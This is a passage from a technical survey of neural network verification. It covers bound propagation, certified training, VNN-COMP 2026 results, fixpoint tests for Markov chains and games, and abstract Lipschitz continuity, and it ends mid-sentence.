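In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bring semidefinite reasoning into bound propagation for ℓ2 perturbations. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, so linear bounds based on intervals must cover many points that no perturbation reaches. Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the tilted one can be far too wide in some directions.

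The 2026 version keeps the tilted shape. This would normally require checking a large semidefinite condition at every step, but the method checks weighted row sums of the matrix instead. The same kind of argument proves the AOL and SLL layers non-expansive. On five networks without Lipschitz regularization, the method raised the share of images with a proof by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier method, and by 27 to 63.5 points with branch-and-bound.

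### Training with interval bounds

Interval bounds on an ordinary network are usually too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues showed that training can change this. For each training input they compute the worst-case scores, which combine the lower bound for the true class with the upper bounds for all the others. The loss is

κ · (cross-entropy of the actual scores) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy of the worst-case scores).

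In the small network at (2, 1) with ε = 1, the cross-entropy is 0.05 for the actual scores and 0.87 for the worst-case scores (0.64, 0.96). Using the bound of 0.76 on the lead instead lowers the worst-case value to 0.38. Training lowers the second term by enlarging the lead or narrowing the intervals. It can narrow them by shrinking the weights, or by moving a neuron's whole input interval below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero.

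Training on the worst-case term from the start is unstable. The recipe therefore starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target, which may exceed the radius used for testing.

The results surprised researchers who had expected training to need tighter relaxations. In 2018, certified robust accuracy rose from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, and from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Gowal and colleagues got these figures by running an exact solver on the trained networks for up to ten minutes per image. On ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, they certified 6.1% of images at radius 1/255, compared with the 0.1% that a constant classifier would reach.

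Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 radius has been slow since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. A timeout means the verifier α,β-CROWN reached no verdict within 1000 seconds.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timeouts |
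|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255 the best certified accuracy is 3.5 points higher than in 2018, and these networks misclassify more than 40% of unperturbed images. At 2/255 the verifier now times out too often to determine whether the wide or the narrow network is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts. If all the undecided images were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the narrow network's would be 72.6%.

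### Luna and the 2026 verification competition

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two leading verifiers, compute linear bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library written in Python. Luna, by LeCates and Wu, implements the same analysis in C++, so that verifiers in other languages can use it. It runs the interval rule first to find the unstable neurons, then tightens their intervals with backward passes, and only then bounds the output. While optimizing the slopes, it never lets an intermediate interval become wider than the best one found so far.

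LeCates and Wu compared the two programs on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 competition. On ordinary processors, Luna's average bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on five sets, equal on four and looser by at most 0.22% on two. Luna returned bounds for 1974 of 2004 instances within five minutes each, and auto_LiRPA did so for 1887. On a graphics processor, both returned bounds for every instance, and Luna was between 1.5 and 4 times as fast. These counts include instances where the bounds did not settle the question.

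In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, tools must prove a property or find a counterexample for each instance within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The main track in 2026 had 3373 instances from 24 benchmarks, including image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. The table lists the four highest-scoring tools and a deliberately simple baseline. The last column includes missing counterexamples.

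| Tool | Approach | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch-and-bound | 1982 | 1182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several domains with branch-and-bound | 1947 | 1161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch-and-bound | 1586 | 1093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds with clause learning from SAT solvers | 1639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | an attack, then linear bounds without branching | 544 | 1007 | 14 |

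α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. The comparison with SuperSimple suggests how much branching and related refinements contribute. The baseline uses the same kind of linear bounds and found 85% as many counterexamples, but only 27% as many proofs. Vibecheck, in second place, is a program that the coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers.

Networks trained for certification remain hard to verify. One benchmark has 60 instances from the MTL-IBP networks above, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

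Some proofs that earn points may be wrong, because the correct answer for most instances isn't known in advance and the organizers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances from small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool refuted the other 77, so ACT received full points. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

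### When to propagate sets and when to use a Lipschitz bound

For ℓ∞ perturbations, set propagation is usually the better choice because it is never looser than the layer product and takes little more time. A tighter global constant can still give a better bound at some inputs. At (2, 1) with radius 1, the exact constant of 2 guarantees a lead of 1.00, while linear bounds guarantee 0.914. However, computing exact constants is feasible only for tiny networks.

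For ℓ2 perturbations, the best method depends on how the network was trained. The small network has orthogonal layers, and at (2, 1) its Lipschitz constant gives the exact radius of 2.12. Intervals that start from the ℓ2 ball certify 1.88, and linear bounds certify 2.02. The differences grow with width, because an orthogonal n × n matrix can widen a box by a factor of up to √n while leaving the radius of a ball unchanged.

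Chiu and colleagues measured this on larger networks. The table gives the percentage of images for which each method proved robustness. The last column gives the percentage that withstood an attack, which no sound method can exceed.

| Network | Lipschitz-regularized | ℓ2 radius | Layer product | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | New method with branching | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | yes | 1.0 | 29 | 1.5 | 39 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
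| MNIST, ConvLarge | yes | 0.3 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | yes | 24/255 | 33 | 0 | 3 | 58 | 59.5 |
| MNIST, CNN-small | no | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 29.5 | 86.5 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | no | 32/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

On the regularized ConvLarge, the layer product proved robustness for 77% of images at about one second each, while β-CROWN used its full 150 seconds on every image and proved none. The layer product proved nothing on the two networks without regularization, so set propagation was the only option there. β-CROWN did beat the layer product on the regularized network in the first row, which was small enough for branching to help. The new method proved the most in every row, but it took 7 to 49 seconds per image on these networks.

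A global Lipschitz constant can be reused for every input and gives the certified radius directly from the margin. Set propagation has to be repeated for several values of ε at each input to find the largest radius it can certify, and its bounds loosen as ε grows and more neurons become unstable. If the perturbations do not form a norm ball, as with the brightened pixels, set propagation can start from the actual set, while a Lipschitz bound has to cover a ball that contains them all.

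## Finding which components a perturbation reaches

Interval propagation and related methods bound how far each output can move. A coarser analysis finds only which outputs move by the full size of the perturbation, and for some functions a finite table gives this exactly. Baldan, Eggert and colleagues (2021), in *Fixpoint Theory*, developed this table for a problem in program verification. Equations with loops can have several solutions, and an algorithm that has found one may need to know whether it is the smallest. A solution is not the smallest if some group of its components can all drop by the same amount and still satisfy one another's equations, so the algorithm needs to find which components a drop can reach at full size.

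### Increases between 0 and 1

The theory covers functions on vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1, such as probabilities or pixel values. To stay in this range, addition stops at 1 and subtraction stops at 0:

x ⊕ y = min(x + y, 1), x ⊖ y = max(x − y, 0).

Both operations act on each component of a vector separately. The norm ‖a‖ is the largest entry of a, which for these vectors is the ℓ∞ norm. A function f is non-expansive in the directed sense if

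‖f(b) ⊖ f(a)‖ ≤ ‖b ⊖ a‖ for all a and b.

The difference b ⊖ a is zero wherever b is not above a, so it measures only increases. The condition therefore requires that if no input rises by more than δ, no output rises by more than δ, however far any inputs fall.

Every such function is monotone. If b ≤ a in every component, then b ⊖ a is zero, so f(b) ⊖ f(a) is also zero, which means f(b) ≤ f(a). Applying the condition in both directions, from a to b and from b to a, shows that the function is also non-expansive in the ordinary ℓ∞ sense. The converse is false, because the function 1 − x preserves every distance but turns a decrease into an increase.

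Baldan and colleagues give a simpler test for monotone functions. A monotone function is non-expansive if raising every input component by the same θ never raises any output by more than θ.

### Which network operations qualify

Maxima, minima and weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1 all pass this test, so max-pooling and average-pooling do too. Sorting also passes, because the kth largest entry is the largest of the minima over all groups of k entries. A neuron passes if its weights are non-negative and sum to at most 1, and its output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Composing functions that pass, or placing them side by side, gives another function that passes.

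A negative weight breaks monotonicity, because raising that input lowers the output. For example, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 is non-expansive in ℓ∞, since the absolute values of its weights sum to 1. But it rises by the full δ only if x1 rises and x2 falls, which a list of raised components cannot describe. The small network has a negative weight in each of its two matrices, and most trained networks have many. The ℓ∞-distance neurons described earlier have no such weights but are usually not monotone either, because their output falls as the input rises toward the stored point.

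*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (late 2026) uses monotonicity to verify networks. It writes a function as Φ₊ − Φ₋, where both parts are non-decreasing. Evaluating both parts at the lower corner l and upper corner u of a box then bounds the function between Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) and Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l). For 0.6x1 − 0.8x2 on the box [1, 3] × [0, 2], this gives [−1, 1.8], the same bounds as the interval rule.

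*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) builds networks that are monotone by design. Each branch takes a maximum over the inputs, or over linear functions of them, and passes the result through a monotone sub-network. The output is the minimum over all branches. These networks can approximate monotone functions with steep slopes, so they need not be non-expansive.

### Recording the outputs that rise by the full amount

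The approximation belongs to one particular input a. Components that already equal 1 have no room to rise, so the method leaves them out. For a set S of the remaining components and an increase δ, it works in three steps:

1. Raise every component in S by δ. Call the resulting vector α(S).
2. Apply f to this vector.
3. List the outputs that have risen by at least δ compared with f(a). Call this operation γ.

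The result is f♯(S) = γ(f(α(S))), a set of outputs.

Baldan and colleagues use the example a = (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1), where f subtracts 0.3 from every component and replaces negative results with 0, as a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 does. In the table, the first three components of a increase by δ = 0.1.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
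| a after the increase | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| f(a) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| f after the increase | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Outputs 2 and 3 rise by 0.1, but output 1 does not change because the first component still does not exceed the amount subtracted. Therefore f♯({1, 2, 3}) = {2, 3}. The same reasoning gives f♯(S) = S ∩ {2, 3} for any other set S.

Larger increases give shorter lists. If δ is above 0.1, component 3 reaches 1 before it has risen by δ, so only output 2 can appear in the list. If δ is above 0.6, component 2 also reaches 1 before it has risen by δ, so the list is always empty.

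The maps α and γ form a Galois connection, provided δ is at most the smallest room to rise among the components that have any. For every b between a and a ⊕ δ,

α(S) ≤ b exactly when S ⊆ γ(b).

This makes γ(b) the largest set of components that one can raise by δ without exceeding b. In the example, the smallest room to rise is 0.1, at component 3. The vector b = (0.3, 0.45, 1, 1) gives γ(b) = {1, 3}, because component 2 has risen by only 0.05. Applying α to this set gives (0.3, 0.4, 1, 1), which omits component 2's rise. With δ = 0.2 the connection fails, because α can raise component 3 by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, and γ then leaves out a component that α has raised.

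The letters have swapped the roles they had earlier. Here the description is the set S, and α turns it into a vector.

### Why one table covers every small increase

Shrinking δ can only add outputs to the list. Suppose raising S by δ raises an output by the full δ, and let θ be any smaller increase. We can raise S by θ first and then by the remaining δ − θ. Because f is non-expansive, the second step raises the output by at most δ − θ, so the first step must raise it by at least θ. The output is therefore also on the list for θ.

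A vector with finitely many components has finitely many sets S and possible lists. As δ shrinks, the lists can only grow, so below some threshold ι they stop changing. Baldan and colleagues compute ι by finding, for each set and each output, the largest increase that still reaches the output in full. ι is the smallest nonzero value among these, or the smallest room to rise if that is smaller. In the subtraction example, ι = 0.1. From here on, f♯ means the table for increases up to ι.

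The main theorem is a soundness statement. For every δ above zero and every b between a and a ⊕ δ,

γ(f(b)) ⊆ f♯(γ(b)).

An output can rise by the full δ only if f♯ includes it for the set of inputs that rose by the full δ. Smaller rises in the other inputs never make any other output rise by the full δ. For δ up to ι, the two sides are equal, which is the completeness half of the theorem.

The proof again splits the increase in two. Let S be the set of inputs that rise by exactly δ, and suppose every other input rises by at most δ − η for some η above zero. The first step raises only the inputs in S, by η. The second step completes the increase, adding at most δ − η to every input, so it raises each output by at most δ − η. An output that rises by δ in total must therefore have risen by at least η in the first step, so it is in f♯(S).

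### A pooling layer

A layer has three inputs, y1, y2 and y3, and two outputs, max(y1, y2) and the average of y2 and y3. At a = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the outputs are 0.5 and 0.7. Raising y2 by 0.05 raises the maximum by the full 0.05, to 0.55, but the average by only half that, to 0.725, so f♯ lists only the maximum.

| Inputs raised by 0.05 | Rise of the maximum | Rise of the average | Listed by f♯ |
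|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| y2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | maximum |
| y3 | 0 | 0.025 | neither |
| y1, y2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | maximum |
| y1, y3 | 0 | 0.025 | neither |
| y2, y3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | both |
| y1, y2, y3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | both |

The last column is the same for every increase up to 0.1, which is all the room y3 has.

An output missing from the list may still change. The theorem guarantees only that it rises by less than δ, and the rise can be very close to δ. For example, if 99 of the 100 inputs to an average rise by δ, the average rises by 0.99δ, but f♯ does not list it. The list would therefore be a poor guide to which outputs are safe from an attacker.

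The theory adds almost nothing to the certificates in the earlier sections, because non-expansiveness already limits every output's rise to δ, and knowing that an unlisted output rises by slightly less hardly changes a certified radius. Whether an output rises by δ or by less does matter in a loop, where a change that shrinks a little on every pass dies out instead of persisting at full size.

### Building the table from simple parts

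Listing every set S would take 2ⁿ rows for n inputs, so Baldan and colleagues give a rule for each basic operation instead. The same construction works for decreases, where we lower the components in S by δ and list the outputs that fall by the full δ. This version, written f♭, leaves out the components that are already 0.

| Output | Rises by the full δ if S contains | Falls by the full δ if S contains |
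|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | never |
| Copy of one component | that component | that component |
| Maximum | at least one of the largest components | all of the largest components |
| Minimum | all of the smallest components | at least one of the smallest components |
| Average | every component with positive weight | every component with positive weight |

The rules for rising and falling differ only when there are ties. If two inputs both equal 0.5, raising one raises their maximum, but lowering one leaves it unchanged.

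For a composition, one applies the table for the first function, then the table for the second, computed at the first function's output. Suppose a second layer takes the minimum and the average of the two pooled values 0.5 and 0.7. Raising y2 gives the list {maximum} after the first layer. The second layer's minimum equals the smaller pooled value, 0.5, which is the listed maximum, so it rises in full. The average would rise in full only if both pooled values did, so it is not listed. Direct calculation confirms this. When y2 rises by 0.05, the minimum goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and the average from 0.6 to 0.6375, three quarters of the full rise.

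In *A Monoidal View on Fixpoint Checks*, Baldan, Eggert and colleagues (2023) formalized this with category theory and used it to build a tool, UDEfix. The user draws a function as a diagram of basic operations, and the tool derives the approximation from it.

The 2023 paper also considers vectors with infinitely many components, where a common threshold may not exist. For example, let component n equal 0.3 + 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4, ..., and let f subtract 0.3 as before. Lowering component n by δ lowers its output by the full δ only if δ ≤ 1/n, and no positive δ satisfies this for every n. The paper therefore lists an output if some positive δ reaches it in full. With this rule, composing two tables is no longer guaranteed to give exactly the table of the composition, except for functions that only copy or rearrange components.

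### Testing whether a fixed point is the least

A fixed point of f is a vector a with f(a) = a. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone function on these vectors has a least and a greatest fixed point, and there may be others in between. The theorem also makes it easy to bound the least fixed point from above, because every a with f(a) ≤ a is greater than or equal to it. It is harder to show that a given fixed point is the least one.

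The test starts with the set of all nonzero components of a and applies f♭ repeatedly. The set can only shrink, so it stops changing after at most one round per component. The fixed point a is the least one exactly when the final set is empty.

To see why, suppose first that a is not the least fixed point. Let δ be the largest gap between a and the least fixed point, and let S be the set of components with this gap. Going from a down to the least fixed point lowers the components in S by the full δ. Both vectors are fixed points, so the same components of f's output also fall by δ, and soundness gives S ⊆ f♭(S). Applying f♭ repeatedly therefore never removes S.

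Conversely, suppose a non-empty set S survives. Let a′ equal a except on S, where it is lower by a small δ. Every output in S falls by the full δ, and no other output rises, so f(a′) ≤ a′. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the least fixed point is at most a′, so a is larger than the least fixed point.

Baldan and colleagues illustrate the test on a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. The chain has four states, and it stops when it reaches u. From x it goes to y or u with probability ½ each, from y it always goes to z, and from z always back to y. The probabilities t of eventually stopping satisfy

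t(u) = 1, t(x) = ½t(y) + ½t(u), t(y) = t(z), t(z) = t(y).

A chain that enters y or z never stops, so the true values are t(y) = t(z) = 0 and t(x) = ½. These values are the least fixed point. But the equations also hold for any common value of t(y) and t(z), including the case where every value is 1.

We test the solution in which every value is 1. The starting set is {x, y, z, u}. The value at u is constant, so u drops out in the first round. x drops out in the second round because it averages over u, which is no longer in the set. The states y and z depend only on each other, so they remain. The final set {y, z} shows that this solution is not the least and that its values at y and z are too high.

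At the true solution, only x and u have values above zero. As before, u drops out of the set, and x drops out because it also depends on y, which is already 0 and cannot fall. The final set is empty, which proves that this is the least solution.

The version for increases, f♯, tests in the same way whether a fixed point is the greatest. At the true solution, x, y and z are below 1. The state x drops out because u is already 1, but y and z support each other's increase, so this solution is not the greatest fixed point.

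### From a failed test to a better solution

When a set survives, lowering the values of its components lets the iteration continue downward from there. In the example, lowering y and z from 1 to 0 and applying the equations once more gives the true solution.

Lowering a surviving set by a large amount can work even when lowering it by a smaller amount fails. Baldan and colleagues describe another chain, with three states, that can never stop. Once it reaches state 1 or state 3 it stays there, and from state 2 it moves to each of them with probability ½. The values (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) solve the equations, although the least solution is zero everywhere, and all three states survive the test. Lowering the values by 0.1 works, as does lowering them by 0.9, which takes every value to 0. Lowering them by 0.5 gives (0, 0, 0.4), where the equation for state 2 returns 0.2, above its new value of 0. A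 binary search for the largest valid step is therefore reliable only up to the smallest value in the surviving set.

Baldan and colleagues point out a simpler remedy for Markov chains. Finding all the states that cannot reach a terminal state and setting their values to zero gives the equations a single solution. They consider the theory more useful for Markov chains when proving lower bounds from a vector that is not a fixed point.

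The rule for lower bounds applies when a ≤ f(a), and it runs the test only on components where a and f(a) are equal. If the final set is empty, a lies below the least fixed point. In the first chain, let the guess be t(x) = 0.4, t(y) = t(z) = 0 and t(u) = 1. The equation for x gives 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so x is not tested, and the test removes u immediately. This proves that the chain, started from x, stops with probability at least 0.4.

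This rule is sound but not complete. Take f(m, q) = (max(m, q), 1), whose only fixed point is (1, 1), and the guess (0.4, 0.3). The guess is below the fixed point, and f maps it to (0.4, 1). The first component is unchanged and alone attains the maximum, so the test does not eliminate it and the rule is inconclusive.

### Games and distances between systems

The method is more useful for simple stochastic games, for which modifying the equations in this way does not work. In such a game, a token moves over a graph. A player called Max chooses the next node at some nodes to maximize the final payoff, and a player called Min chooses at others to minimize it. At the remaining nodes, either the move is random or the game ends with a payoff between 0 and 1. A game that never ends has payoff 0. The expected payoffs when both players play optimally are the least fixed point of a function made of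 maxima, minima, averages and constants, so the rules in the table above apply directly.

Strategy iteration solves these games by fixing one player's choices, computing the other's best reply and then improving the first player's choices. Starting from a poor strategy for Min, it approaches the solution from above and can stop at a value that is too high. Baldan and colleagues give an example in which each player can either take a payoff or move to a shared random node. The payoff is 1 for Min and a smaller amount, such as 0.1, for Max. The random node leads back to Min or Max with equal probability. If Min starts by taking the payoff of 1, all three nodes get the value 1. Min then sees no gain in switching to the random node, which has the same value.

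The test keeps all three nodes, because Min's node has the random node among its smallest options, Max's node has the random node as its only largest option, and the random node depends on the other two. Lowering all three values by 0.9 gives the correct value of 0.1. At this value, Max's node has two equally good options, one of which is a constant, so the test removes Max's node. It then removes the random node, and finally Min's node.

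Baldan and colleagues ran strategy iteration from above and from below on 1000 random games of each of several sizes. With 100 nodes, iteration from above got stuck 751 times at a fixed point that was not the least, and the test let it continue each time. Solving all 1000 games of this size took 60 seconds from above, 51 seconds from below and 19 seconds with plain iteration from zero. Plain iteration was faster, but it only approaches the solution, sometimes exponentially slowly, while strategy iteration reaches it exactly. When the final payoffs were all 0 or 1, iteration from above never got stuck in games with 60 or more nodes, so how much the test matters depends on the game.

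*A Lattice-Theoretical View of Strategy Iteration* (Baldan, Eggert and colleagues, 2022) extends both algorithms to any function whose components are each the minimum or maximum of finitely many simpler functions. One new application is to energy games, in which moves use or supply energy and one player must keep the energy level from falling below zero. Solving these games directly avoids the linear programming that is usually needed if they are first translated into simple stochastic games.

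Another application is to behavioral distances, which measure how differently two states of a system behave. Baldan and colleagues give an example from 2021 with three states x, y and z that carry the labels 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. From x the system can stay or move to z, and from z it can only move to x. The distance between x and z then satisfies

d(x, z) = max(0.2, d(x, z)),

where 0.2 is the difference between their labels. Setting all three distances to 0.5 satisfies every equation, and the test leaves only the pair of x and z, whose distance supports itself. The smallest solution for this pair is 0.2. The paper gives 0.3, which satisfies the equation but is not the smallest value that does.

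### Learned functions

No published work appears to apply this theory to a trained neural network. The papers above apply it to Markov chains, games and comparisons between systems.

The closest link to machine learning is work by some of the same researchers on functions that one can only estimate. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program estimates the probabilities of a system's moves by sampling. The expected total reward is again the least fixed point of a monotone, non-expansive function, but the program has only a sequence of estimates f_n of it. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) shows that the exact least fixed points of these estimates can fail to converge to the true one. For example, the functions f_n(x) = (1 − 1/n)x + 1/n approach the identity, whose least fixed point is 0, but the only fixed point of every f_n is 1.

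Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions*, therefore use an iteration that keeps pulling its values toward zero:

x_(n+1) = (1 − β_n) · (x_n + α_n · (f_n(x_n) − x_n)).

The learning rate α_n controls how far each step follows the current estimate. The factor 1 − β_n shrinks the result, which corrects values that keep one another too high. The β_n must approach zero faster than the α_n, but slowly enough that the sum of the β_n is infinite. Under these conditions, the iteration converges to the true payoffs of a simple stochastic game as the sampled probabilities and rewards improve. For the functions approaching the identity, the iteration converges to the correct value of 0 with β_n = 1/n and α_n = 1/√n, but not with learning rates that approach a positive limit.

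The set-based test cannot replace this iteration. It is exact for the function it is applied to, so an arbitrarily small error in that function can reverse the result. At x = 1, lowering the input by δ lowers f_n by (1 − 1/n)δ, which is less than δ, and the test correctly shows that 1 is the least fixed point of f_n for every n. For the identity, the output falls by the full δ, and the test shows that 1 is not the least fixed point. This difficulty does not arise with a trained network, because its weights are available exactly. The main obstacle there is that many of them are negative.

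## Bounding changes in properties instead of values

The numerical size of a perturbation can be a poor guide to its importance. Reversing a file changes the byte at almost every position, but a program that counts how often one byte occurs should return the same number. Adding a few characters can matter far more. If a website inserts a user number into a database query without checking it, typing "3 OR 1 = 1" instead of "3" returns every user's record, because the added condition is always true.

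In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026) therefore measure distances between properties of the data. A function satisfies abstract Lipschitz continuity (ALC) with constant k if the distance between its output properties is always at most k times the distance between the corresponding input properties.

### Closure operators and pre-metrics

A closure operator ρ describes a property by mapping a set of values S to a larger set, which contains everything that the property does not distinguish from S. It must meet three conditions:

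- It never loses a value, so S ⊆ ρ(S).
- It is monotone, so S ⊆ T implies ρ(S) ⊆ ρ(T).
- Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ρ(ρ(S)) = ρ(S).

For example, the sign closure maps {−3, −1} to the set of all negative integers and {−1, 1} to the set of all nonzero integers. Closure operators are another way to write the abstractions introduced earlier. If α and γ form a Galois connection, applying α and then γ is a closure operator.

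A pre-metric d assigns a distance, possibly infinite, to each pair of elements, and the only requirement is that d(x, x) = 0. It need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality, and different elements may have distance 0. Such distances are useful in program analysis. For example, the distance from a set S to a set T can be defined as the number of elements in T that are not in S, or infinity if T does not contain all of S. The distance from {0, 1, 4} to {0, 1, 4, 10} is then 1, but the distance in the other direction is infinite.

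With a closure η for inputs and ρ for outputs, f satisfies ALC with constant k if

d_out(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · d_in(η(x), η(y)) for all x and y.

In program analysis, x and y are usually sets of inputs, and f(x) is the set of all results. If x and y have the same property, the right-hand side is zero for every k, so the distance between the output properties must also be zero.

One could also build the property into the distance and call the condition ordinary Lipschitz continuity. Campion and colleagues keep the property and the distance separate because other fields state their requirements in terms of properties, and this lets them compare ALC with those requirements.

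### Counting a byte pattern

A simple malware detector counts how often the byte "a", which stands for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. The input closure maps a file to the set of all its reorderings. The input distance is the smallest number of single-byte edits needed to turn one file into some reordering of the other. Without the closure, this would be the Levenshtein distance used earlier for text classifiers.

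The output closure replaces the count with the range of ten that contains it, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The output distance is the difference between the upper ends of two ranges.

| Change to the file | Input distance | Count of "a" | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder "ab" to "ba" | 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Add one "a" | 1 | 3 → 4 | 0 |
| Add one "a" | 1 | 9 → 10 | 10 |

The detector satisfies ALC with k = 10. Each edit changes the count by at most 1, so the count moves by at most one range, and reordering has no effect. The last row shows that no smaller constant works.

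Whether a finite k exists depends on the choice of property. If the input closure kept only the length of the file, a file of ten "a"s and a file of ten "b"s would be at distance 0. Their counts of "a", 10 and 0, would still fall in different ranges, so no finite k would satisfy the bound.

### Consequences for program analysis and security

Under some conditions, ALC implies that an analysis is complete in the sense defined earlier, where describing the input first loses no precision in the description of the output. Suppose a monotone f satisfies ALC with the same closure ρ for inputs and outputs, and only equal properties have distance 0. The sets x and ρ(x) have the same property, because ρ(ρ(x)) = ρ(x). Their outputs must then have the same property, whatever the size of k, so ρ(f(x)) = ρ(f(ρ(x))), which is completeness.

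This makes ALC a demanding condition for neural networks. The earlier example with the points (0, 0) and (4, 3) showed that intervals are not complete for the first row of W1 in the small network. So with intervals as the property, this row has no finite ALC constant over all input sets, even though it is non-expansive in ℓ2. The same argument applies to any linear neuron with at least two nonzero weights.

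An analysis may also describe its input by a property other than the one for which ALC is known. Its error is then at most k times the largest distance between an input and its description, measured through the known property. Campion and colleagues give the example of a program that moves an integer step by step toward 0 and 1 and collects every value it passes, so {3} becomes {0, 1, 2, 3} and {−2} becomes {−2, −1, 0, 1}. The program's constant is 1 for signs, with distance counted as the number of sign classes added. An analysis that records only whether the input is even or odd has to allow for negative inputs. The theorem limits its error to 2 sign classes, and the true error is at most 1.

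In computer security, abstract non-interference requires that inputs with the same property η lead to outputs with the same property ρ, so someone who sees only ρ of the output learns nothing about the input beyond η. ALC implies abstract non-interference for every k, again provided that only equal output properties have distance 0. In the detector example, the reported range reveals nothing about the order of a file's bytes.

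### Why a constant of zero means robustness at every radius

For a classifier, ρ can merge classes into groups, such as animals and vehicles. Abstract robustness at radius ε requires that any two inputs at most ε apart receive predictions from the same group. If every class is its own group, this is ordinary robustness at every input.

ALC with k = 0 and the plain input distance is equivalent to abstract robustness at every finite radius. If ALC holds with k = 0, any two inputs at a finite distance have output properties at distance 0, so their groups are equal. Conversely, if the classifier is abstractly robust at every finite radius, any two inputs at a finite distance r have the same group by robustness at radius r, so their output properties are at distance 0. For inputs at infinite distance, Campion and colleagues set 0 · ∞ = ∞, so the condition always holds.

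Robustness at one radius is a weaker condition than k = 0, which requires any two inputs a finite distance apart to have the same label. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and a classifier labels the first two "low" and the others "high". It is robust at every radius below 9, but k = 0 fails because 1 and 10 have different labels.

The example works because of the gap between 1 and 10. If the inputs are all real vectors and the distance is a norm, requiring robustness at every input, even for one positive radius ε, forces all inputs into the same group. This is because one can go from any input to any other in steps shorter than ε, and no step may change the group. A positive k does not help, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close while their groups stay a fixed distance apart.

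Two different digital images with 8-bit pixels have a gap of at least 1/255 between them in ℓ∞. If different groups are at distance 1, every classifier on these images therefore satisfies ALC with k = 255, so the bound is uninformative. A useful certificate for predicted classes has to be local, comparing one given input with its neighbors. Campion and colleagues leave a local version of ALC to future work.

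### Why constants do not simply multiply

Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply under composition, but the composition of two functions that satisfy ALC may not satisfy it. This can happen even when both functions are programs that return their input unchanged. The first program has constant 1 if we compare both its inputs and its outputs by parity, and the second has constant 1 if we compare both by sign. When we run the first and then the second, we compare the initial inputs by parity and the final outputs by sign. The inputs 2 and −2 are both even, so their distance is 0, but their outputs have different signs, so the distance between the outputs is positive and no finite k can bound it.

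The missing condition is a link between the property known after the first program and the one needed before the second. Let ρ be the first program's output closure and η′ the second program's input closure. If some finite t satisfies

d(η′(u), η′(v)) ≤ t · d(ρ(u), ρ(v)) for all u and v,

then the composition has constant k1 · t · k2. In the counterexample no such t exists, because 2 and −2 agree on the first property and differ on the second. If the two closures are the same, t = 1 and the constants multiply as usual. A change of norm between two layers has a similar cost. If the first layer's bound is in ℓ∞ and the second layer's constant assumes ℓ2 for its d inputs, then t = √d.

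Campion and colleagues build this condition into a set of proof rules for whole programs. The rules generalize those of Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, which compare values directly. Besides the condition for composition, there are conditions for branches and loops:

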